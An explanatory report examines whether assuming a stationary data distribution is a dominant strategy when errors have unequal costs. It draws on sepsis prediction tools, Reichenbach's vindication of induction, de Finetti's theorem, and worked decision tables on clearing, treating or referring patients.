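# Is assuming a stationary data distribution a dominant strategy when errors have unequal costs?

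## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases with recorded outcomes and then applies to new cases. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals to estimate which patients will fall seriously ill. Model builders nearly always treat new cases as if they came from the same source as the old ones. One defence of this habit is that it has no downside, since no other method would work either if the future turned out unlike the past. This claim about choice under uncertainty is hardest to judge when some mistakes do far more harm than others and users can decline to rely on the model.

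Sepsis, a severe response to infection that can cause organs to fail, is a case of this kind. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released one such tool in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), which supported the work. The Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently from the developer, so differences between patients may not fully explain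 the poor results. Results at other hospitals were also mixed. A common measure of such tools, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a random patient with the illness scores higher than a random patient without it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range for the Epic tool from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

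The second version of Epic's model, which each hospital can adjust to its own records, performs better, but its performance still varies from place to place. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment beforehand. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% of visits at one system and 7.1% at another. To catch 60% of its sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set its cut-off at 37. If Michigan had relied on Emory's results and used the same cut-off, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases, and some of those patients would have waited longer for treatment. Emory's staff would have answered many more false alarms if they had used Michigan's cut-off.

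Many hospitals could make this mistake. A national survey found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Of those hospitals, 80% got at least some of it from their records supplier, and 71% said they checked the accuracy of all or most of their models.

### The stationarity assumption

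In this report, x is the information a model receives about a case, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and y is the outcome. The training distribution, P, gives the probability of each combination of x and y among the cases used to train the model. The deployment distribution, Q, gives the probability of each combination among the cases on which the model is later used. The stationarity assumption is that training and deployment cases come from one unchanging distribution, so P = Q. Any difference between P and Q is called a distribution shift.

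Textbooks usually state the stationarity assumption together with independence, in the phrase "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). Two cases are independent if learning about one does not change the probabilities for the other. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. For example, patients who infect one another are not independent, even if their hospital's mix of patients never changes, while patients at a new hospital may be independent of one another but come from a different distribution.

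An i.i.d. training sample does not show that the data in deployment will follow the same distribution. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman argued for judging models by their accuracy on test data, and wrote that the theory assumed only that the data were i.i.d. from some unknown distribution. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, conjecture that he meant the distribution about which one wants predictions, though he did not state this condition. They add that practitioners have since often applied his approach without it.

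The question concerns the narrower sense of "stationary", P = Q, but the word also has a wider technical sense. Statisticians call a process stationary if the joint probabilities for any stretch of observations stay the same when the whole stretch moves in time, even if neighbouring observations depend heavily on each other. For example, a ward that switches at random, with fixed odds, between long quiet spells and long outbreaks is stationary in the long run. But if a model is trained only during a quiet spell, the patients will be quite different when an outbreak begins, and P = Q fails for that model.

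Ordinary training depends on it. Most learning algorithms look for the rule f with the lowest average loss on the training data:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training cases and ℓ is the loss from predicting f(xᵢ) when the outcome is yᵢ. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and the method empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The user cares about the expected loss under Q. By the law of large numbers, the empirical risk of any given rule approaches its expected loss under P as n grows, but this doesn't imply that it approaches the expected loss under Q. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes ERM as a practical strategy that people adopt in the hope of approximately minimising the true risk.

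Held-out testing also depends on P. Because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data, developers fit it on some of the cases and measure its errors on the rest. In K-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into K parts and use each part once as the test set. These methods guard well against overfitting. But a random split draws both the training and test cases from P, so the test estimates expected loss under P, however large the test set is.

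Medical statisticians call this internal validation and distinguish it from external validation, a test on patients from another place or time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much internal validation can miss. A deep-learning model for detecting hip fractures in radiographs reached an AUC of 0.78 on a random held-out set. When researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on age, sex, weight, recent falls and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner and the priority of the doctor's order, it fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned a good deal about which scanner took the image and how urgently the doctor had ordered it. That information helps with test cases from the same hospitals but may be worthless elsewhere. External validation remains the exception in some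 fields. Fewer than half of the studies in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, reported it.

### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), and the usual names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives concise definitions.

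- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, while the probability of each outcome given the inputs stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) has the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and goes to work at night.
- **Label shift:** the outcome rates change, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. In the example from *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), prevention lowers the rate of infection, but infected patients look as they did before.
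- **Concept shift:** the relation of inputs to outcomes changes. Dive into Deep Learning points to the names Americans give to soft drinks, which differ by region for the same drink.

The inputs may not fully determine the outcome, since two patients with identical records can fare differently. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore uses a probability for each label given the input x, which also allows for hidden causes and errors in the labels.

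Label shift is easy to underrate because the illness itself has not changed. If a patient's test results are ten times as common among people with sepsis as among people without it, then by Bayes' rule the results multiply the patient's odds of sepsis by ten. The patient's probability of sepsis is then about 43% at a hospital where 7.1% of patients have it, but about 18% at one where 2.2% do. A model trained at the first hospital will continue to report 43% at the second, however many patients it was trained on. It will still rank patients in the right order, so its AUC may not reveal the error.

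Some evidence suggests that real differences between hospitals can take roughly this form. In patients with heart failure, *Validation of prediction models* found that baseline risk varied substantially between centres and periods, while the effects of individual predictors hardly varied. Pure label shift would produce that pattern, since it moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount. Better care that lowered everyone's odds of dying by the same proportion would also produce it, but that would count as concept shift.

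Different kinds of shift can also occur together. Van Calster and colleagues recount how the average risk predicted by EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, rose from 5.6% to 7.6% for British and Irish patients between 2001 and 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The rising predictions mean that the patients had changed, and the falling death rate among patients who looked riskier means that the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed too. Changing the definition of the outcome has a similar effect, because the same patient record could count as a case under one definition but not under another. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from a University of Michigan institute, one of the Michigan researchers says that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis but had defined sepsis by billing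 codes.

### Actions, states and losses

Whether an assumption can do worse than an alternative depends on the alternative and on the range of possibilities considered. Between 1939 and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a framework for such comparisons, which Dominitz and Manski restate for predictive algorithms. A decision maker has a set of actions, a list of states of the world she considers possible, and a loss function L(c, s) that gives the loss from action c in state s. She wants the lowest loss but does not know which state is true.

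For a predictor, a state is one possible pair of training and deployment distributions. An action can be a procedure that turns any training data into decisions about patients. Because the training data are partly random, Wald scored a procedure in each state by its expected loss over all the training samples that state might produce. A held-out test measures the loss of one fitted model on one sample.

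The loss function sets the cost of each kind of error. A count payoff, a score that counts correct outputs, gives a missed case of sepsis the same weight as a false alarm. With asymmetric error costs, the two have different weights, and this changes the right decision. If needless treatment costs F and a missed illness costs M, treatment has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of illness exceeds F/(F + M). That threshold is 50% when the costs are equal and 25% when a missed illness costs three times as much as needless treatment. Abstention means declining to predict at a known cost, for instance by referring the patient to a doctor. It is another action with its own losses.

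An action d weakly dominates another action c if its loss L is no higher than c's in every state s (L(d, s) ≤ L(c, s)) and strictly lower in at least one (L(d, s) < L(c, s)). A dominant strategy is an action that weakly dominates every alternative. An action is admissible if no alternative weakly dominates it.

Admissibility is easy to satisfy. If false alarms have a cost, and the list of states includes every population in which nobody has sepsis, then never raising an alert is admissible, because any procedure that sometimes raises one does worse in some such population. Dominance is very hard to satisfy, because a single alternative that does better in one state refutes it, even if that alternative does worse in every other state. The verdict also depends on the list of states. Including only states with P = Q assumes the answer, while including every pair of distributions allows cases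 like the example in Dive into Deep Learning, in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and the pictures stay the same.

Where no action is dominant, the decision maker needs some other way to choose. If she can put credible probabilities on the states, she can minimise average loss. If she cannot, Wald's minimax rule picks the action whose largest loss over all states is smallest:

min over c of max over s of L(c, s)

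Leonard Savage, who found this rule "ultrapessimistic", proposed in 1951 to compare regrets instead. The regret of an action in a state is its loss minus the loss of the best action for that state, and minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

min over c of max over s of [L(c, s) − min over d of L(d, s)]

(In the theory of repeated prediction, regret usually means the loss beyond that of the best available method over the whole run.) If every method fails badly in some state, that state can determine the minimax choice, but it adds almost nothing to any method's regret, because no method could have done better. Dominitz and Manski prefer minimax regret because an action with small maximum regret is close to the best in every state.

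### True, sensible or dominant

People who defend the stationarity assumption may mean that it is true, that it is a sensible default, or that it is a dominant strategy. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

The stationarity assumption is true or false of a particular pair of distributions. It is false for two health systems with sepsis rates of 2.2% and 7.1%, each measured over tens of thousands of visits. It can still be a sensible default if shifts are usually small, or if nobody knows which way they will go and correcting for them is expensive. Such a default is justified by how often it works well, and evidence about the case at hand overrides it. Dominance does not depend on frequency. An assumption that held at nineteen hospitals out of twenty would not be dominant if some alternative did better at the twentieth. A false assumption could be dominant if no other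 procedure did better in the states where it fails, and this is what it means to claim that assuming stationarity loses nothing.

Fitting a model under the assumption is also different from acting on its output as if the assumption held. Dominitz and Manski call estimating a probability and then choosing as though the estimate were correct "as-if optimization". In their treatment problem, the expected regret of doing so is the loss from choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the chance that the estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold. They work this out for a training population identical to the population of interest. In that case, a good estimator's chance of error shrinks with more data, but under a shift it may grow.

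For example, if needless treatment costs 1 and a missed illness costs 3, the threshold for treatment is a 25% probability of illness. At the second hospital, the patient with the 43% score has a true probability of 18%, so treatment has an expected cost of 0.82 and watchful waiting 0.55. A doctor who takes the score at face value treats the patient, with a regret of about 0.27. More data from the first hospital would only make the doctor more certain of that choice.

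She can avoid this without discarding the model. If she knows the local rate of sepsis and has reason to think that only the rate has changed, she can convert 43% into 18% with simple arithmetic. If she doesn't know what has changed, she can test the scores on local records or have a colleague examine the patient. In each case, she uses a model fitted as if P = Q but doesn't assume P = Q when she acts. An experiment in which no other training method beats ERM would therefore not settle whether she should act on the raw score.

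## The argument that assuming stationarity costs nothing

The most careful version of the claim that assuming stationarity loses nothing comes from philosophers' replies to David Hume, who asked in 1739 what could justify induction. Induction means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, and every such inference relies on the new cases resembling the old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* (2006) presents Hume's difficulty as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot prove the resemblance, because a world in which it fails involves no contradiction. Past experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from past experience already assumes it.

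In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* (1938), Reichenbach accepted both halves of the dilemma but thought Hume had demanded too much. A proof that induction will succeed would justify using it, but a weaker argument may be enough. Reichenbach imagined a doctor who tells a gravely ill man that she doesn't know whether an operation will save him, but that if anything can, an operation will. The man has good reason to agree to the operation, although nobody has told him he will probably live. Philosophers call this kind of defence a vindication. It shows that a method is the best available bet without showing that it is reliable.

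The doctor knows about operations from experience, so her advice already depends on induction. Reichenbach therefore had to show, without using induction, that induction will succeed if anything does. To do so, he gave it a precise aim, which was to find the limits of relative frequencies. If m of the first n patients have sepsis, the relative frequency is fₙ = m/n. It has a limit p if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a number N such that

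|fₙ − p| < ε for all n ≥ N.

Reichenbach's rule, now usually called the straight rule, is to estimate p as fₙ and revise the estimate as new cases arrive. If p exists, the estimate must eventually come within any chosen margin of p and stay there. This follows from the definition of a limit and needs no other assumption about nature. But nobody can know in advance that p exists, and Reichenbach admitted that the world may be too disorderly to have such limits.

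Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, lays out the resulting argument in steps:

1. Either the world is uniform, so that limiting frequencies exist, or it is not.
2. If it is uniform, induction finds those limits in the long run.
3. If it is not uniform, no method of prediction succeeds.
4. Induction is therefore never worse than any other method, and it may be better.

### The argument as a decision table

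Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach’s Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, turned this reasoning into a decision problem with two actions and two states.

| | Nature is uniform enough | Nature is not uniform enough |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Assured success in the long run | No success |
| Do not use induction | Possible success in the long run | No success |

Shaffer assumes only that assured success is better than possible success, and that possible success is better than none. He doesn't need probabilities for the two states, so someone who knows nothing about the odds can use his argument.

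Shaffer then applies two decision rules, maximin and dominance. Maximin means choosing the action whose worst outcome is best, and is Wald's minimax rule stated for payoffs instead of losses. Both actions have the same worst outcome here, so they tie. Shaffer breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, where assured success beats possible success. Induction also weakly dominates the alternative, because it does as well in one column and better in the other.

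Both conclusions follow from the table, but the table has only one row for everything a person might do instead of using induction. A dominant strategy has to weakly dominate each alternative separately, and a particular alternative might also be certain to succeed in a uniform world, and so tie with induction. Shaffer remarks in a footnote that one could make the same argument for any other inductive rule. The table may then give a reason to use some inductive rule, but it gives no reason to choose one over another. Reichenbach himself claimed less than dominance. According to Briesen, he held that induction is the only method we can prove to be at least as good as every other, and he left open whether other methods might be just as good.

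Two columns are also too few. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, objected in 1966 that uniformity comes in degrees. Shaffer agrees and offers a graded version of the argument, but in that version induction does worse than random guessing in worlds with too little uniformity. Shaffer says that a procedure no better than chance is no method at all. That may be a reasonable use of the word "method", but a decision maker can still guess at random, and a dominant strategy has to do at least as well as guessing in every state.

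### Predictive methods and held-out data

In a preliminary draft, *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, Huegerich (2025) applies similar reasoning to statistical models. He defines a predictive method as a complete procedure for turning inputs into a prediction. Such a method has a track record even if nobody used it at the time, because a researcher can test it on held-out cases.

Suppose only one known method has a perfect record on some class of similar tasks. Huegerich argues that if reliable methods exist for that class, they must have succeeded so far, and only this one has. If none exist, using this method cannot reduce anyone's chance of predicting reliably. He concludes that there is "nothing to lose" by using it. An engineer should design a bridge with Newtonian physics rather than astrology, because if bridges can be designed reliably at all, only Newtonian physics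 has shown that it might be a way to do so.

Huegerich judges rules by their track records, which gives him a way to choose between them that Reichenbach lacked. Suppose ten data points lie on a straight line. Countless other curves also pass through them, but fitting a straight line to eight of the points would have predicted the other two, and hardly any procedure for choosing one of the other curves would have done so.

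The weak step is the claim that a reliable method must have succeeded so far. This is true of a method that works on the whole class, past and future, but a hospital needs a method that works on its next patients. The hip-fracture model did well on held-out images partly because it had learned which scanner took them. A model that ignored the scanner could have scored worse on that test but better at a new hospital. Huegerich also concedes that when methods give probabilities, as medical risk scores do, a reliable method may not have the best record so far, because of luck. He still recommends the method with the best record because it seems closest to the true probabilities.

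His worked example does not assume P = Q. The known data cover values of x from 0 to 3.5, and the task is to predict y for values up to 5. He fits each method to the data up to x = 2.5 and tests it on the data from 2.6 to 3.5, rather than holding out points at random. A straight line does better than a fourth-degree polynomial, which bends away from the data. He is assuming that the step from the known data to the new data will resemble the step from the fitted data to the test data. He says that equal weights for all past tasks may be appropriate if the new task is a random draw from the same distribution, and that otherwise the weights should reflect similarity to the new task. In an unfinished note in the draft, he asks how one can justify the assumptions behind cross-validation. In a footnote, he sets aside cases in which the loss depends on the size or direction of the error, so his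 argument does not yet cover asymmetric error costs.

### What convergence leaves open

Reichenbach knew that his proof covers many rules. If cₙ is any correction that shrinks to zero as n grows, then fₙ + cₙ has the same limit as fₙ. The newer entry by Leah Henderson, also under the title Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, gives a family of rules from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that illustrates the difficulty. For two possible outcomes, they estimate the probability that the next patient will be ill as

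(m + k)/(n + 2k),

where k is any positive number. Suppose 2 of a ward's first 20 patients had sepsis. The straight rule puts the next patient's risk at 10%. Carnap's formula gives about 14% if k = 1 and 30% if k = 10. All these estimates converge to the same limit, but a doctor who treats patients above a risk of 25% would treat the next one under the last rule and not under the others.

Reichenbach replied that the straight rule carries the smallest risk, and that the choice matters little because all the rules agree in the end. Briesen adds that the straight rule is simpler, and that the others work only because they gradually approach it. These are reasons for a scientist with unlimited time to prefer the straight rule, but they don't show that its estimate is the most accurate after 20 patients.

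Convergence can also take arbitrarily long. If a record begins with 1,000 patients from a hospital where 7.1% have sepsis and continues with patients from a hospital where 2.2% do, the limit is 2.2%. The straight rule still gives 4.65% after 1,000 patients from the second hospital, and about 2.7% after 9,000.

Another rule uses only the more recent half of the record. For even n, its estimate is 2fₙ − fₙ/₂, where fₙ/₂ is the frequency in the first half. If fₙ converges to p, so does this estimate, so Reichenbach's proof covers it too. In the example, it reaches 2.2% after 1,000 patients from the second hospital. When nothing has changed, it is usually less precise than the straight rule because it ignores half the data. Neither rule dominates the other, and because the proof covers both, it gives no reason to prefer the straight rule, which assumes stationarity by treating old and recent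 cases alike.

Developers who fit a model once and then leave it alone don't even follow the straight rule. A sepsis rate fixed at 7.1% in the model will never approach 2.2%, however many patients the model scores. Reichenbach's guarantee applies only to people who keep revising their estimates as outcomes come in.

Briesen doesn't think relying on the long run defeats the argument. The straight rule will still find a limit if there is one, and he takes our uncertainty about whether we have reached it as a sign that science is open-ended. That seems fair for science as a whole, but a doctor can't wait for the long run before deciding about a patient.

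### When other methods succeed

Briesen thinks the most damaging objection is to the premise that no method works in a world without uniformity. Suppose the share of people who die after eating a certain mushroom never settles to a limit. A soothsayer could still correctly predict whether each person who ate one would die, even though there would be no limiting frequency for the straight rule to estimate.

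Reichenbach answered that the soothsayer's success would itself be a regularity. Anyone could use the straight rule to estimate how often she was right, and then follow her advice. Defenders of the vindication conclude that induction succeeds whenever any method does. But people who rely on her record must wait until it is long enough to convince them, and by then they may already have made the errors her advice would have prevented.

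Copying successful methods can also go wrong indefinitely. In an example from Briesen, two forecasters always disagree and take turns at being right, so that each is right half the time. Someone who always copies the winner of the last round will be wrong every time. (Gerhard Schurz's meta-induction, which averages the predictions of many methods according to their past success, avoids this trap.)

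Briesen tries to repair the argument by applying it only to the choice of methods. He calls a method reliable if the limiting frequency of its correct predictions is above some threshold, such as 0.8. If a reliable method exists, the straight rule will identify it in the long run by tracking its successes. If none exists, no procedure can find one. This makes the disputed premise true by definition. Briesen then argues from actual track records that scientific methods are more reliable than clairvoyants and faith healers. He acknowledges that this second step is empirical, and that the problems of the long run and of rules with a shared limit remain.

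The repaired argument supports tracking how well methods perform in use. Briesen says it does not justify sticking with ordinary induction about events if another method builds up a better record. For a hospital, this is a reason to check a model's predictions against its own patients' outcomes and drop the model if the predictions are poor, rather than skip the check by assuming that P = Q. Briesen's definition of reliability also uses a count payoff, so where 2.2% of patients have sepsis, a tool that never raises an alert would count as highly reliable. It would be right 97.8% of the time but miss every case.

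No soothsayer is needed to show that methods can work when P and Q differ. The doctor in the earlier example knew that only the sepsis rate differed between two hospitals, so she could convert a reported risk of 43% into the correct 18%. A defender might answer that she was still using induction, because she assumed that test results meant the same thing at both places. That is true, but it stretches "induction" to cover any method that projects some regularity from old cases to new ones. If "uniform" means P = Q, it is false that no method works without uniformity. If "uniform" means that some regularity or other persists, the premise is more plausible, but it doesn't tell anyone to assume P = Q. (The no-free-lunch theorems concern a more extreme case, in which every possible future counts equally.)

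Elliott Sober, John Norton and Samir Okasha make a similar point about Hume. According to Henderson's entry, they hold that each inductive inference depends on its own assumption about how the future will resemble the past, rather than on one principle of uniformity shared by all. For example, a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect to be under 40 on all the rest. Deciding which regularities will last requires knowledge of the particular case, so the hospital needs to know something about its patients.

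### Degrees of failure and the option not to bet

Shaffer's table has the same entry, "no success", for both actions when nature is not uniform enough. *Going For Broke* (Cohen, 2010) helps to show when equal entries are reasonable by comparing Reichenbach's argument with desperate strategies in games. An ice hockey team that is one goal down near the end may replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. This raises the team's chance of scoring, but the other side's chance even more. The team can accept the risk because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

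Bridge can be different. Cohen describes a player who can make her contract only if the king of trumps is in the hand on her right, although the bidding suggests it is on her left. She may play as if it were on her right, since nothing else can win. But in some forms of the game, the penalty is larger for falling two tricks short than for one. If playing that way risks falling two short, a safer line may be better, even though she is then sure to fall one short.

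Cohen thinks that induction has no counterpart to these degrees of defeat, so the bridge player's reasons for caution do not apply to it. This is plausible if the question is whether to look for patterns in nature at all, but much less plausible if it is whether to rely on a particular model. A hospital using a sepsis tool has reasons for caution like the bridge player's, because a tool that fails can miss a few more patients than expected or most of them, and doctors who trust its low scores may do worse than doctors who never saw the scores.

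A bridge player has to play a card, but people who use predictive models can often decline to rely on them. Briesen discusses a version of this objection. If we want both to have true beliefs and to avoid false ones, suspending judgement is better than using induction in a world where every method fails, because it produces no false beliefs. Briesen accepts that this defeats the argument on purely epistemic grounds. His only reply is that we have to make predictions to survive, so suspending judgement is often not an option.

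Whether abstention is an option depends on the case. A driver approaching a bend has to predict how the car will respond to the wheel, but a hospital can send an uncertain case to a doctor. The doctor also relies on induction, though not necessarily on the data that trained the model. Shaffer's table includes abstention under "do not use induction", where it counts as a complete failure if nature is not uniform enough. If abstention had its own row and did better than a wrong prediction in that case, using induction would no longer dominate.

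### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A different defence of treating old and new cases alike starts from a judgement that their order is irrelevant. Let Xᵢ be 1 if patient i has sepsis and 0 if not. A doctor regards the patients as exchangeable if, for any pattern of outcomes, her probability stays the same when the outcomes are rearranged among the patients. For three patients, for example,

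Pr(1, 0, 0) = Pr(0, 1, 0) = Pr(0, 0, 1).

This is a weaker condition than independence. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black. On one natural assignment, the probability of red is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 on the second if the first was red, and 3/4 on the third if the first two were. The draws are not independent, since each provides evidence about the mix, but their order makes no difference.

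The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an infinite sequence as exchangeable must assign probabilities of a particular form. For a sequence of zeros and ones, the probability of a given series of n outcomes with k ones is

∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ),

where μ is a probability distribution over numbers θ between 0 and 1. This is the formula the doctor would use if she believed that every patient had the same unknown chance θ of sepsis, that the outcomes were independent given θ, and that μ described her uncertainty about θ. If μ is uniform, the probability of two ones in a row is ∫θ²dθ = 1/3. Dividing by the probability of one on the first draw, which is 1/2, gives the 2/3 from the urn.

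The doctor doesn't have to believe that such a θ exists. If she judges the order of the cases irrelevant, consistency requires her to predict as if it did. If the sequence includes both the training cases and the deployment cases, she must treat them all as draws from one unchanging distribution. The theorem thus supports the stationarity assumption without relying on the long run or on the claim that all other methods would fail. Henderson calls exchangeability a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. But the theorem does not require the doctor to regard her patients as exchangeable. That judgement may rest on an assumption about the world, and if so, she still faces Hume's question of what justifies it.

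The theorem also does not make the assumption dominant. Suppose 500 patients in a row do not have sepsis and the next 500 all do. With a uniform μ, the doctor puts the next patient's risk at 501/1,002, or 50%, as she would if the same cases had arrived in a mixed order. A colleague who thinks order may matter would suspect an outbreak and expect the next patient to have sepsis. If there is an outbreak, he will predict better than she does.

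A doctor can also make a weaker judgement than full exchangeability. Under partial exchangeability, she treats order as irrelevant among patients at the same hospital but allows that hospitals may differ, so she need not assume that one hospital's sepsis rate applies to another. If learning which hospital a patient came from would change her estimate of his risk, partial exchangeability fits her opinions better.

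### What a vindication can establish

Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, quotes the philosopher Laurence BonJour's complaint that Reichenbach gives us no reason to think any inductive conclusion is even likely to be true. Reichenbach would have agreed, since his argument is for someone who has to act without knowing the odds. It can show that trying induction is reasonable when the only alternative is to give up on prediction, but not how much to risk on the result.

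The argument also applies only at an early stage of inquiry. Reichenbach distinguished "primitive knowledge", before anyone has made any inductions, from "advanced knowledge", in which earlier inductions provide evidence about how likely later ones are to succeed. He stated his rule only for cases where nothing is known about the probabilities of the possible limits. Shaffer likewise restricts his table to the primitive stage. Hospital staff are long past that stage. They can compare sepsis rates across sites, look up how similar models have performed elsewhere, and test a new model on their own records before relying on it. With that evidence, they can ask how likely a shift is and which correction would help.

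Reichenbach wrote in 1936 that we would have to renounce the assumption of induction only if we knew it to be false. We don't know that nature has no lasting regularities, so his defence of induction in general passes this test. But we sometimes know that P and Q differ, as they do between health systems with very different sepsis rates. In such a case, a doctor who assumes that P and Q are the same is assuming something known to be false, which Reichenbach's defence doesn't justify.

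## Testing dominance when errors have unequal costs

Shaffer's table records only whether a method succeeds. A hospital also needs to know how serious each mistake would be, and once the table accounts for this, assuming stationarity may no longer be the best choice in every state. An invented example shows how this can happen.

### A screening example

Suppose a tool sorts patients into high and low risk of some illness, and a patient has just scored low. The hospital can clear him (send him home untreated), treat him anyway, or refer him to a specialist who always gets the answer right. Clearing an ill patient does 100 units of harm. Treating a healthy one does 10, counting side effects and expense, and a referral does 4. Clearing a healthy patient or treating an ill one adds no harm.

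In the training data, 1% of low scorers were ill. If the distribution hasn't changed, 1% of this hospital's low scorers are ill too. But it may have shifted so that 10% of them are ill, and the patient's score doesn't indicate which is true. The expected cost of clearing the patient is 100 times the probability that they are ill, and the expected cost of treating them is 10 times the probability that they are healthy.

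| Expected cost per patient | Unchanged (1% ill) | Shifted (10% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 10 |
| Treat | 9.9 | 9 |
| Refer | 4 | 4 |

A hospital that assumes stationarity looks only at the "unchanged" column and clears the patient. Clearing has the lowest cost if the assumption is true, but it isn't dominant because it costs 10 if the assumption is false, when another option would cost 4. Referral isn't dominant either, because it costs 3 more than clearing when nothing has changed. Referral does dominate treating, which costs more in both states.

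Now suppose the hospital uses a count payoff, with one point for a correct decision and nothing for an error or a referral.

| Expected points per patient | Unchanged (1% ill) | Shifted (10% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Treat | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Refer | 0 | 0 |

Clearing scores highest in both states, so it is dominant. Only the scoring has changed from before. Assuming stationarity loses nothing here if predictors are judged by their share of correct outputs, even though clearing would send home ten times as many ill patients if the distribution shifted.

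This result depends on scoring a referral the same as a mistake, which the hospital does by counting correct decisions. If it counted errors instead, referral would produce no errors in either state and would itself be dominant. A hospital that wants to penalize referrals, but differently from errors, has to decide by how much.

Clearing can also lose its dominance under a count payoff. Suppose the hospital adds a state in which 60% of low scorers are ill. Treating would then be right 60% of the time and clearing only 40%. Clearing would cost 60, while treating and referral would each cost 4. Under the count payoff, clearing stays dominant as long as no listed state has more than half of the low scorers ill. With the costs above, it stops being dominant if more than 4% are ill in any listed state, because clearing then costs more than referral.

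### How likely a shift has to be

If the hospital can put a probability q on the shifted state, it can compare average costs. Clearing costs

1 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 1 + 9q,

which is less than 4 if q is below 1/3. A hospital that thinks a shift less likely than that should clear the patient, and one that thinks it more likely should refer him.

The limit depends heavily on the cost of a missed illness. If that cost is M, clearing is cheaper than referral when

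0.01M(1 + 9q) < 4, or q < (400/M − 1)/9.

| Cost of a missed illness | Cost of clearing, unchanged | Cost of clearing, shifted | Clearing is cheaper than referral if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 4 | q is below 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | q is below 1/3 |
| 300 | 3 | 30 | q is below 1/27 |
| 400 | 4 | 40 | never |

When M rises from 100 to 300, the limit falls from 33% to under 4%. Without a shift, clearing now costs 3, only 1 less than referral, and a shift adds 27 instead of 9. A hospital would need good evidence to be confident that the probability of a shift was below 4%. If M is 400 or more, referral dominates clearing, so the probability of a shift no longer matters.

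Assuming stationarity can be a dominant strategy even when errors have unequal costs. If a missed illness costs 40, four times as much as needless treatment, clearing is still dominant. Dominance fails when the illness rates in the possible states lie on opposite sides of a rate at which the best decision changes. If a missed illness costs 100, clearing and referral cost the same at an illness rate of 4%, which lies between the possible rates of 1% and 10%.

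Shifts can also make patients healthier, which considerably strengthens the case for assuming a stationary distribution. Suppose that after a shift the illness rate is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Clearing a patient then costs about 5 on average if there has been a shift, and it costs less than referral unless the probability of a shift exceeds about 74%. But the two possibilities don't cancel out, because the lower rate saves only 0.9 per patient while the higher one adds 9. A hospital that doesn't know which way its patients will change should therefore still expect a shift to raise the average cost of clearing them.

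### Choosing without a probability of shift

If the hospital has no credible value for q, it can use Wald's minimax rule or Savage's minimax regret rule. The action with the smallest loss, and therefore zero regret, is clearing if nothing has changed and referring if there has been a shift.

| | Largest cost | Regret, unchanged | Regret, shifted | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
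| Treat | 9.9 | 8.9 | 5 | 8.9 |
| Refer | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Both rules favour referral. (If the hospital is willing to choose at random, it can do better still on regret. Referring two-thirds of low scorers and clearing the rest gives a regret of 2 in either state.)

If no specialist is available, the rules give different answers. The minimax rule selects treating every low scorer, because treating has the smallest maximum cost, 9.9 against 10 for clearing. This lowers the worst-case cost by 0.1, but if nothing has changed, treating costs 8.9 more per patient than clearing. Minimax regret selects clearing, whose largest regret is now only 1, because the best alternative after a shift is to treat at a cost of 9.

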